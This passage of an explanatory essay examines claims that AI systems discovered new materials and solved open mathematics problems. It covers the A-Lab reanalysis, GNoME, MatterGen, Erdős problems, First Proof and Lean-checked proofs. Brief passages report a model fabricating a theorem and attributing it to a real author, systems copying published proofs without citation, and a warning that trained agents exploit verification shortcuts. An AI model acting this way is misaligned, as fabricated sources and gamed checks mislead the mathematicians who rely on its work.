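where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature, and the factor of one half is there because only half of the atoms are metals. This ignores any energy cost of mixing, but it is nearly three times the 11 meV that favoured the ordered crystal over the separate oxides. At absolute zero the term vanishes, so a calculation for that temperature leaves it out. Leeman and colleagues add that a different recipe might still produce the ordered form.

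### What the A-Lab reported

The A-Lab team began with the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals. They selected entries missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of crystals that people have made or found. They then removed any composition that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 should survive in air. The team chose 58 whose ingredients were easy to get.

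For each target, a model trained on published recipes generated up to five ways to make it. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them, held them at full temperature for four hours, ground the product and measured it with X-rays for eight minutes. One program identified the compounds and another did the refinement. If the target made up less than half of the product, a planning algorithm searched for a better recipe.

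The planning worked well for CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate. The first recipes produced two intermediate compounds, and the reaction stalled because turning them into the target would release only 8 meV per atom. The algorithm tried other ingredients and found a route through a different intermediate, which releases 77 meV per atom when it forms the target. This route reached a yield of 75%.

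The A-Lab tested 355 recipes. Szymanski and colleagues reported that it made 41 of the 58 targets, 35 of them from the recipes based on the literature and six through the planning algorithm. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously reported making 52 of the 58 targets.

The check for novelty was weaker than it looked because it could miss known disordered compounds. The Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, and the ICSD lacks many known ones. These compounds also tend to appear in the literature under formulas with fractional subscripts, such as Ni₀.₂₅Mg₀.₇₅O, which a search for the equivalent Mg₃NiO₄ can easily miss.

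### The reanalysis by Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues

Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton, the senior members of Leeman's group, raised doubts soon after the paper appeared. They had only the published graphs for their full reanalysis, so they digitised the curves, reconstructed the measured patterns and refitted them with the same software the A-Lab uses. They acknowledged that the reconstructed data were poorer than the originals and did not claim that their fits were definitive.

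They discussed 43 products and tallied the problems in the 36 that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes. Some compounds had several problems, so the counts add up to more than 36.

| Shortfall | Compounds (of 36) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support a conclusion | 18 | KMn₃O₆, where the fit misses major peaks |
| The fit uses a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
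| Nothing shows the predicted order, and a disordered version is known | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ |
| The compound was already in the ICSD | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

The second shortfall came from a step the A-Lab team had disclosed. When an ordered structure fitted badly and they suspected disorder, they fitted a disordered version instead and still counted the target as made. Leeman and colleagues report that in most of these cases the disordered version was already in the ICSD.

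The finding that two thirds of the successes were probably known disordered materials comes from the 24 compounds in the third row. The evidence is stronger for some of these compounds than for others. Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, which the A-Lab team classed as a partial success, should have a very strong diffraction peak at 17.9° if its nickel and antimony atoms are ordered. The strong peak is missing, which is good evidence against the predicted ordering.

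For MgTi₂NiO₆, however, order would only slightly change the heights of existing peaks, and the A-Lab's data cannot settle the matter. Five compounds of lead and antimony raise a similar difficulty. In one of them the open question is whether tin and antimony are ordered, and since tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, X-rays hardly distinguish them. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986. (They are relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used.)

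Where the data fit both the known compound and the ordered one, Leeman and colleagues chose the known compound. That is the right rule for judging a claim of discovery, because whoever makes the claim must prove it. But it shows only that the A-Lab team had not proved their case, not that the ordered compound was absent.

Leeman and colleagues accepted that three of the 43 products matched the predictions: MnAgO₂, Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ and CaFe₂P₂O₉. All three were in the literature by the time the A-Lab paper came out, so the group concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

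This slightly undervalues the result for CaFe₂P₂O₉, the only one of the 43 in which they found no significant problem. According to the corrected supplement, the compound was first reported in 2023, as the natural mineral crocobelonite, after the A-Lab team had submitted their paper. The A-Lab apparently made a correctly predicted compound before anyone had described it in print, and needed its planning algorithm to do so. One such result in 17 days is respectable for a new laboratory, though far short of 41.

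### Why the counts differ

Accounts of the dispute give 43, 41, 40 and 36 successes, and the last of these numbers has two meanings.

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 43 | The 41 below, plus two that people made by changing the procedure |
| 41 | Targets that the A-Lab reportedly made by itself, as of 2023 |
| 40 | The 41 without Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which the team later removed |
| 36, in the reanalysis | Products that were at least half target, including the two that needed human help |
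| 36, in the correction | The 40 without four inconclusive cases |

The two that needed help were Mg₃NiO₄, which team members reground and reheated, and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, which they made at a higher temperature. The 43 also include seven partial successes, in which the target was less than half of the final product by weight. The original headline figure of 41 included all seven.

### The replies and the correction

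Gerbrand Ceder, who co-supervised the project, replied to Palgrave soon after the criticism. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported that he offered new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. He conceded that a human could do a "higher-quality" refinement, and said the aim was to demonstrate "what an autonomous laboratory can achieve".

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published their *Author Correction* more than two years after the paper. They removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ from the successes because they had mistakenly included it in the training data, a small case of data leakage. They also refitted the X-ray patterns by hand and reported confirming 36 of the 40 remaining successes. For the other four, X-rays alone could not distinguish the target from known compounds. Reviewers examined the new analysis.

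The A-Lab team wrote that readers could misinterpret the original claims of novelty, which had meant that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper. It described the targets as new to the laboratory, but it also said that 52 of the 58 had no earlier synthesis reports and that the team had verified their novelty against experimental sources. Whatever the team intended, this was a claim about the scientific literature, and it was wrong. The paper did warn that its search was not exhaustive, so a weak search is enough to explain the mistake.

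The corrected supplement shows how far wrong it was. It lists an earlier report of the same or a closely related composition for 44 of the 57 remaining targets. These reports also help to explain the A-Lab's success rate:

| Earlier report of the same or a related composition? | Targets | Made or inconclusive | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 44 | 38 | 6 |
| No | 13 | 4 | 9 |

The 42 compounds in the third column include the two that needed human help. The success rate is 86% where chemists had already made something similar, and at most 31% where they had not. This makes sense because the first recipes came from a model trained on the literature, and the team found that these recipes worked better when the target closely resembled a known material. The overall success rate is therefore a poor guide to how the A-Lab would do with compounds that are really new. Four of the compounds classed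 as made or inconclusive have no earlier report, and Leeman and colleagues had judged the original evidence inadequate for all four.

The correction answers the complaint about poor fits. The team checked whether known compounds could explain each pattern, and found that in all 36 confirmed cases a satisfactory fit required including the target compound. They say that many of the samples are impure, with prominent by-products.

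In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues now count a synthesis as successful if it produces "either an ordered or partially disordered version" of the target, so a known disordered compound counts as a success. Leeman and colleagues could therefore be right about most of the 24 compounds even if all 36 confirmations are sound.

The Ba₂ZrSnO₆ sample can support both accounts. Leeman and colleagues fitted its diffraction pattern as 44% BaSnO₃, 21% BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, and unreacted ingredients. The second compound has the target's composition, but its tin and zirconium atoms are disordered. Leeman and colleagues consider the sample a mixture of known materials from an unfinished reaction, but someone who accepts disordered versions and does not insist on purity would say it contains the target.

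The looser definition is reasonable for testing whether robots can combine given elements into a given framework, but it is too loose for testing whether the predicted crystals exist, because atomic order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

The rest of the correction consists mostly of concessions. The team lower the success rate from 71% to 63%, and the share of recipes that worked from 37% to 30%. They also admit that their automated analysis may not identify mixtures conclusively, though they maintain that it generally gets the main ingredient right. The one-sentence summary in the PubMed Central archive's copy of the corrected paper still credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

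### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

DeepMind's paper covered only prediction. Its researchers used machine learning to propose crystals and DFT to calculate their energies. They reported 2.2 million structures below the existing convex hull, so each had a lower energy than any mixture of the compounds already on it. Fewer than 400,000 remained stable once the hull included all the new structures, because these also had to be compared with one another. The researchers called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

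The stability claim therefore concerns calculated energies at absolute zero. It does not mean anyone has made the crystals or knows how to. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Cheetham and Seshadri welcomed the method as an exciting advance but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Both are experimental chemists with decades of experience finding new materials.

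They looked through the first 250 entries of a smaller archive, GNoME Explorer, and repeatedly found ordered structures where they expected disorder. In TbSmSeO₂, for example, terbium and samarium occupy separate positions. The two ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix, giving the same structure as the known compound La₂SeO₂. If such metals mix freely, GNoME's database can list any number of ordered arrangements that would all be variations on one disordered material when made in the laboratory.

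Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random from the 384,870 in the main database and matched each one to a structure already in the ICSD, usually one with higher symmetry. Ten is a small sample, and all ten would match about one time in eighteen even if only three quarters of the entries in the database had a match. A match means that a similar arrangement of atoms is known, often with different elements, so the exact compound may still be new.

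Their strongest evidence covers GNoME's whole database. Crystallographers sort crystals by symmetry into 230 space groups. The four most common in GNoME's database account for about 35% of its entries, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common groups in the ICSD, only one lacks such a centre, and it accounts for 1% of known structures. Another group accounts for about 8% of the ICSD but only 0.7% of GNoME's entries. Artificial ordering would produce this pattern, because giving similar atoms separate positions lowers a crystal's symmetry. These statistics don't establish how many individual predictions are wrong, but they make it very unlikely that the problem is confined to a few badly chosen examples.

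Other entries are of little practical use because they contain radioactive elements. Cheetham and Seshadri counted 18,138 entries with promethium, actinium or protactinium, and another 23,529 with technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, these make up about 11% of the database. Actinium is also so scarce that a tonne of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of the isotope researchers use.

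There is also evidence in GNoME's favour. Its developers say they trained it on a 2021 copy of the ICSD, and other scientists have since found some of the materials it predicted. The developers count this as a success, and so do Leeman and colleagues, who are otherwise severe. Predicting a compound before anyone reports it is good evidence that the method can work. To estimate how often it works, someone would have to synthesize a random sample of the predicted materials and check each product for order.

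### The compound that tested Microsoft's MatterGen

In January 2025 Microsoft researchers led by Zeni published MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures with requested properties. They discussed the problem of disorder in their paper. To show that the model's proposals could be synthesized, they made TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, in a disordered form.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argued that Microsoft's product was a known material. Chemists had reported a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium in 1971 and worked out its structure in 1972. It has the same framework as Microsoft's product, and their repeating units differ in size by less than 1%. The older compound was in the reference collection Microsoft used to check its predictions for novelty, but the check missed it, apparently because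 the software did not recognise ordered and disordered descriptions of the same framework as related.

Juelsholt also refitted Microsoft's published X-ray data. The original fit assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is impossible and can distort the estimated composition. With realistic vibration, the refit put tantalum in about 43% of the metal positions. The prediction was 33%, and the compound from 1971 has 50%, so the product was closer to the 1971 compound than to the predicted one. Juelsholt cautions that the 43% figure could also be wrong, because Microsoft's paper does not describe the X-ray instrument.

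Juelsholt's subtitle, that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", overstates the case. Juelsholt acknowledges in the paper that nobody had reported the exact composition MatterGen proposed. But chemists already knew that tantalum and chromium mix in this framework over a wide range of proportions, and a new composition within such a range is a discovery only if something about it is special. Resistance to compression was the obvious candidate, but Microsoft measured 169 gigapascals for its product, and the older compound reaches 181. The test shows that MatterGen can propose something a laboratory can approximately make, but it is weak evidence that the model can find new materials.

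### Predictions without a recipe

Newer systems are still much better at proposing materials than at saying how to make them. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests language models on searching for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which would help to cool stacked chips. The company, which is looking for such materials itself, tested seven models released by mid-2026, and all of them found candidates that passed its calculations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, averaging four per run, but only one of its candidates had a plausible route to synthesis, and none of the other models' did. The company was still trying to make the materials in its laboratory when it published the results.

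## Did AI models solve open mathematics problems or find existing solutions?

AI models have done both. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but it had only found papers in which mathematicians had already solved them. In May 2026 another OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture from 1946, and mathematicians confirmed the proof. Many more results have followed, so the October episode no longer reflects what AI models can do in mathematics.

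In October, the OpenAI executive mistakenly treated problems as unsolved because a website did not list a solution, much as the A-Lab team had treated compounds as new because its sources did not list them.

### The ten Erdős problems

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) published more than 1,500 papers and posed over a thousand problems. Some are famous, while others appeared once in an obscure article and attracted no further work. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has collected them since 2023 on a website that labels each one open or solved. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open.

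Scientific American traced the episode to the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney, who had been trying ChatGPT for literature searches. When he entered one of the open problems, it returned a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, went on to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11 others. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke accurately announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open".

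Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. "Found solutions" could just about describe a literature search, but "previously unsolved" was false. Bloom replied that the post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" means only that he personally does not know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil's post came down, and OpenAI employees who had spread the claim apologised, as Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

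Sawhney and Sellke described the work correctly a month later in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), listing the ten as problems with "previously published solutions". They explain that the search was worth doing because Erdős scattered his problems across many publications, and mathematicians have wasted much effort on ones already solved.

An ordinary keyword search often misses these solutions because a paper may use different terms, or its authors may not know that they have solved an Erdős problem. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of problem 1089, which two mathematicians answered in an offhand remark in 1981. Bloom himself called GPT-5's literature search useful and impressive. Over the following months, AI tools helped move about 100 problems into the website's "solved" column, mostly through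 literature searches.

### Seven hundred attempts

Feng and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities, carried out the first large study that also counted failures. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia includes a component that checks its answers, and this passed 212 of them as potentially correct. Mathematicians then examined those answers and set aside 12 as ambiguous. They sorted the other 200 as follows:

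| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the problem Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct, but the solution was already in the literature | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

Most of the 50 answers in the second row relied on loose wording or on a misreading of a technical term. For problem 75, the website had copied Erdős's wording accurately, but Erdős had misstated his own problem. In five of the eight cases in the third row, Aletheia found the existing solution. In the other three, it worked out a solution, and people later found one in print.

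Checking whether the solutions were new took the team longer than checking the mathematics. They at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they and outside experts searched the literature. They thought none of the five would merit a research paper by itself, and some were at the level of graduate-student exercises. They found it "highly plausible" that people had discovered the remaining solutions years earlier and not bothered to publish them.

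Aletheia found a counterexample to Problem 397, and other people later got the same one using GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem then turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. A model may have absorbed the answer in training without anyone being able to tell from its reasoning, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

### Five out of seven and five out of seven hundred

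Suppose two companies each announce that their AI system has solved five open problems, but one tried seven problems and the other tried seven hundred.

The first system succeeded 71% of the time and the second 0.7%. If each attempt cost $300, the first company spent $420 per solution and the second $42,000. A mathematician could reasonably expect the first system to help with another problem of the same kind, but the second almost certainly would not. The first system made only seven attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 95%. Even 30% is far higher than any plausible rate for the second.

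In Google's study, an AI system produced solutions that seemed new for five of seven hundred problems. This supports the conclusion that some of the problems on Bloom's list were within reach of an AI system, but not that the system could usually solve such problems. Because the success rate was low, mathematicians had to judge 200 answers to find those five.

The number of attempts is hard to interpret without some idea of how difficult the problems were. Solving five of the seven hundred most famous problems in mathematics would be a far greater achievement than solving five of seven hundred forgotten ones. A company could also get five out of seven by choosing problems that looked easy.

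Most announcements do not give the number of attempts. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". He had started a public tally of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. The tally is a good record of what people have reported, but it draws on many unconnected efforts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) calls it an "observational register", in contrast to tests with a fixed set of problems.

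### Problems that mathematicians had tried to solve

In January 2026 Tao reported that an AI system had solved problem 728 more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. Nobody had found an earlier solution, although similar results with similar proofs existed. This was an advance on October's results, but the problem was minor.

Problem 1196, which an AI system solved in April, was more mathematically interesting. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The question was whether the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over all members *a* can be noticeably more than 1 when every member is very large, and the answer is no. Eight authors, including Tao, later wrote a paper on "Erdős problem #1196 and beyond", which *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) cites.

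The unit distance problem is far better known. Draw *n* points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. A square grid gives nearly two pairs per point, and in 1946 Erdős showed that a cleverly scaled grid does better, with at least

*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

pairs, for some constant *c*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that this is true of every arrangement, so that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

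On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) unit distances for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number. A group of mathematicians then simplified the argument and verified it by hand, according to *Stellar Colosseum* (2026). Another mathematician, Will Sawin, soon showed that δ can be 0.014114, which is small, but any fixed positive value is enough to refute the conjecture. Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that the full problem remains open, because the best known upper bound is still about *n*^(4/3).

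This result was almost certainly new. Specialists would have known of an earlier solution, whereas an obscure problem can stay on a list of open problems long after someone has solved it. Most specialists also believed the conjecture was true. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the combinatorialist Noga Alon called the result "an outstanding achievement" and recalled hearing Erdős discuss the problem in many lectures.

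A later experiment suggests that the success did not depend on one company's model. *Stellar Colosseum*, a system that coordinates many AI agents, worked on the same problem using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds, it produced a 22-page draft that used the same central approach as OpenAI's proof. However, the people who set up the run already knew the conjecture was false, so they knew the problem was worth the effort.

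In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), which included solutions to more well-known Erdős problems. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he did not say how many (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

Bloom had criticised the use of his website to measure AI progress because many of the problems that AI systems solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. But by September 2026 he considered the solutions to the unit distance problem and two others, numbers 146 and 183, "a watershed moment".

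### Success rates on harder problems

Bloom then helped build a test that counts every attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models 68 open conjectures. Bloom chose them as the hardest and most interesting left on his website, and a human who solved any of them could expect to publish in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

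OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. At that rate, a solution costs about $10,000, which is cheap for an important open problem. The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to express it in Lean.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more conjectures. One was Erdős's problem 1, which dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest that was still open. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but it solved two others in only one of three attempts each. It also completed 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures without solving any. All these attempts cost more than $220,000, so reporting only the five successes would have made the model look much more dependable and much cheaper than it was.

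*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study that used Lean on a broader selection of problems, reported that its agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine are formal statements covering seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously resolved only four of those. The others included a variant and parts of larger problems.

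On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, which makes the success rate roughly 9%. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. Counting only the full solutions lowers the rate to about 6%. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Even at a 6% success rate, producing more than 200 full solutions to open problems is very different from GPT-5's literature search a year earlier. In November, Anthropic's Claude and one of the company's mathematicians followed with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

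### First Proof and its unpublished questions

Open problems have two weaknesses as a test. Somebody may already have published a solution, and a failure is hard to interpret because anyone may be unable to solve the problem. The First Proof project avoids both weaknesses by using questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research without yet publishing the answers.

No model can retrieve a proof that has never appeared online. Each question is known to have an answer, so a failure is evidence about the model. Referees who have seen a correct solution can also recognise a wrong one more easily. In the project's second round, they could quickly reject two answers that tried to prove the opposite of the correct result. A fixed set of ten questions also makes it impossible to hide the failures.

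*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg et al., 2026) posted ten questions for its first round in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted. Anyone could enter, and the organisers released their own solutions after a week. They did not enforce any rules about human help, and they did not grade the entries. Participants argued over correctness in an online forum, so there is no official count of how many claimed solutions failed. According to Harvard FAS, the organisers found some of the answers nearly impossible to check.

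OpenAI attempted all ten questions with an unreleased model. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company said five of its answers had a high chance of being correct. It had also believed its answer to the second question was correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. Its staff sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, and for some questions they picked the best of several attempts. The company acknowledged that a properly controlled evaluation would have been cleaner.

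The organisers ran the second round themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten new questions, giving each system 24 hours and no human help. Two or three experts reviewed each answer without knowing which system had produced it. Of the 39 answers, 17 passed, needing at most small corrections. Three needed major repairs, and the organisers rejected the other 19. Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten questions, but none solved more than six.

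The referees' reports describe very uneven work. On a question about random processes, one system found a new approach and proved a stronger intermediate result than the human authors had. On a geometry question, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by the question's author, and deduced the answer from it. Even when a question is unpublished, systems can borrow from published work. Three systems solved a question about Möbius bands by adapting its author's published proof of a related result, and two of them did not cite that proof.

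The third round, in October 2026, used another ten questions and gave negative marks for wrong answers. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, an academic system that calls several commercial models, solved nine. GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven at a total cost of $36. In June, ProofCouncil had solved six, though a technical fault left one answer missing, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved five at a cost of $117. The June and October questions were different, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but performance probably improved over those four months.

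*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports lower scores of four, three and zero for the other three systems. Anthropic's Siege, which scored three, left five questions unanswered, so it was right on three of the five it attempted. A mathematician who has to check every answer might prefer that to a system that gets four right and six wrong.

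First Proof still measures something narrower than discovery. A correct answer is new to the model, but the mathematicians who set the question already know it, and every question has a fairly short human proof. Some questions are not very hard. One June question had taken its setters only a few hours to answer, and all four systems solved it. Between them, the October systems solved all ten questions, so the fourth round, due in January 2027, may need harder ones to separate the best systems.

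## What does a computer-checked proof establish?

In the second round of First Proof, experts had to read 39 answers and rejected almost half. A computer can do most of that work if the proof is written in Lean. When Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians can treat the theorem as proved, provided that its statement in Lean means what they think it means. But the check covers only the Lean code, not any paper that comes with it, and it does not explain why the theorem is true.

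OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof of its September 2026 Navier–Stokes result. Critics have shown that the two differ in places but accept that the theorem is correct.

### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. In Lean, such a proof is an object that a program can inspect, and a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For example, one function might turn a proof that a number is even into a proof that its square is even. Given a proof that 6 is even, it returns a proof that 36 is even. Lean reports an error if the function is given a proof that 7 is odd, because the function needs a proof that a number is even. Checking a long proof means comparing a vast number of inputs with what each function needs, and none of these comparisons requires judgement.

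People and AI systems rarely write these objects in full. They write shorter instructions, such as a command to verify an equation by ordinary algebra, and Lean expands them into a full proof. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof. If the AI system makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the proof, so users have to trust the kernel but not the AI system.

The kernel can have bugs too. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, published a post-mortem in August 2026 on a bug that affected the kernel's soundness, meaning its ability to reject false theorems. In his slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, he warns that AI agents trained by reinforcement learning "will exploit every shortcut". Others have written independent checkers in different programming languages, and a false proof would have to get past all of them.

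Every proof also rests on axioms, statements assumed without proof. Lean has three standard ones: two statements count as equal if each implies the other, one can pick an element from any non-empty collection, and one can treat equivalent objects as a single object. Few mathematicians would object to any of them. A simple command lists the axioms behind a theorem and reveals any use of "sorry", the word Lean users write to mark a gap they have not yet filled.

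Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library that human experts review. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts its size at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, Hales's theorem about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and 500,000 lines. By contrast, in 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. This is an example of autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into Lean.

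### What people still have to read

Lean cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a simple example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. It states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, and it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

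A mistake that makes the Lean statement false is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean may then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. So someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to read the statement and every definition it uses.

For some theorems this is a lot of reading. Mathlib lacks several of the definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, and one recent attempt to state it took over 10,000 extra lines. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.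 He thinks the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable, because if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the theorem could still be proved if a definition were so broad that it included every group.

Readers can also assume that the Lean code covers more than it does. OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics papers included Lean code for 290 theorems. According to Buzzard's Xena post, in around 38 of these cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" beside the title could easily have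 thought so.

### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units, they are

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = ν∇²**u** − ∇*p* + **f**  and  ∇·**u** = 0

where **u** is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and **f** is an external force, such as the push of a propeller. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of the fluid, and the second equation says that the fluid cannot be compressed. Viscosity tends to even out differences in speed. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly could nevertheless reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity or blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

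OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a blow-up can happen. In the company's example, a smooth force sets a fluid at rest in motion. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, shrinking and stretching as it speeds up. Its speed grows without bound, although its total energy stays finite.

Keeping the force smooth is the difficult part. Anyone can write down an incompressible flow that blows up, substitute it into the equations and define the force **f** as whatever is left over. The equations then hold, but the force usually becomes infinite along with the flow. OpenAI's AI agents had to find a flow whose enormous terms cancel so exactly that the remainder stays smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who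 had built singular flows by combining infinitely many well-behaved layers. Their combined force was not smooth enough for the prize problem.

The official description of the problem offers four statements, and a proof of any one of them solves it.

| Statement | Space | External force | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth |
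| B | Repeating | None | The same |
| C | Infinite | Smooth | For some smooth start and force, no flow stays smooth |
| D | Repeating | Smooth | The same |

OpenAI proved C and D, so it solved the problem as the Clay Institute posed it. But C allows an external force and A does not, so both could have been true. In September, nobody knew whether a fluid could blow up without an external force.

That question interests many mathematicians more. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine that he prefers flows without a boundary because, with no walls to cause a blow-up, "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". The same reasoning applies to the force, since OpenAI's fluid starts at rest and would never move without it. A blow-up without a force is also the stronger theorem, because a force of zero is smooth and such a blow-up would therefore prove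 C as well.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were in dispute with OpenAI over credit for the earlier work, used AI to prove that solutions of the unforced equations can blow up too. As Tao (2026) outlined in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, they computed an approximate flow that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution is close to it. Their proof has a Lean formalisation, but Tao thought the written version needed more work.

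None of this will change weather forecasts or aircraft design. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that the problem mattered mainly as a source of further mathematics, and he worried that an AI-generated solution might spoil it for that purpose. The soundness of the written proof matters a good deal to mathematicians who want to learn from the solution.

### Where the paper and the Lean proof differ

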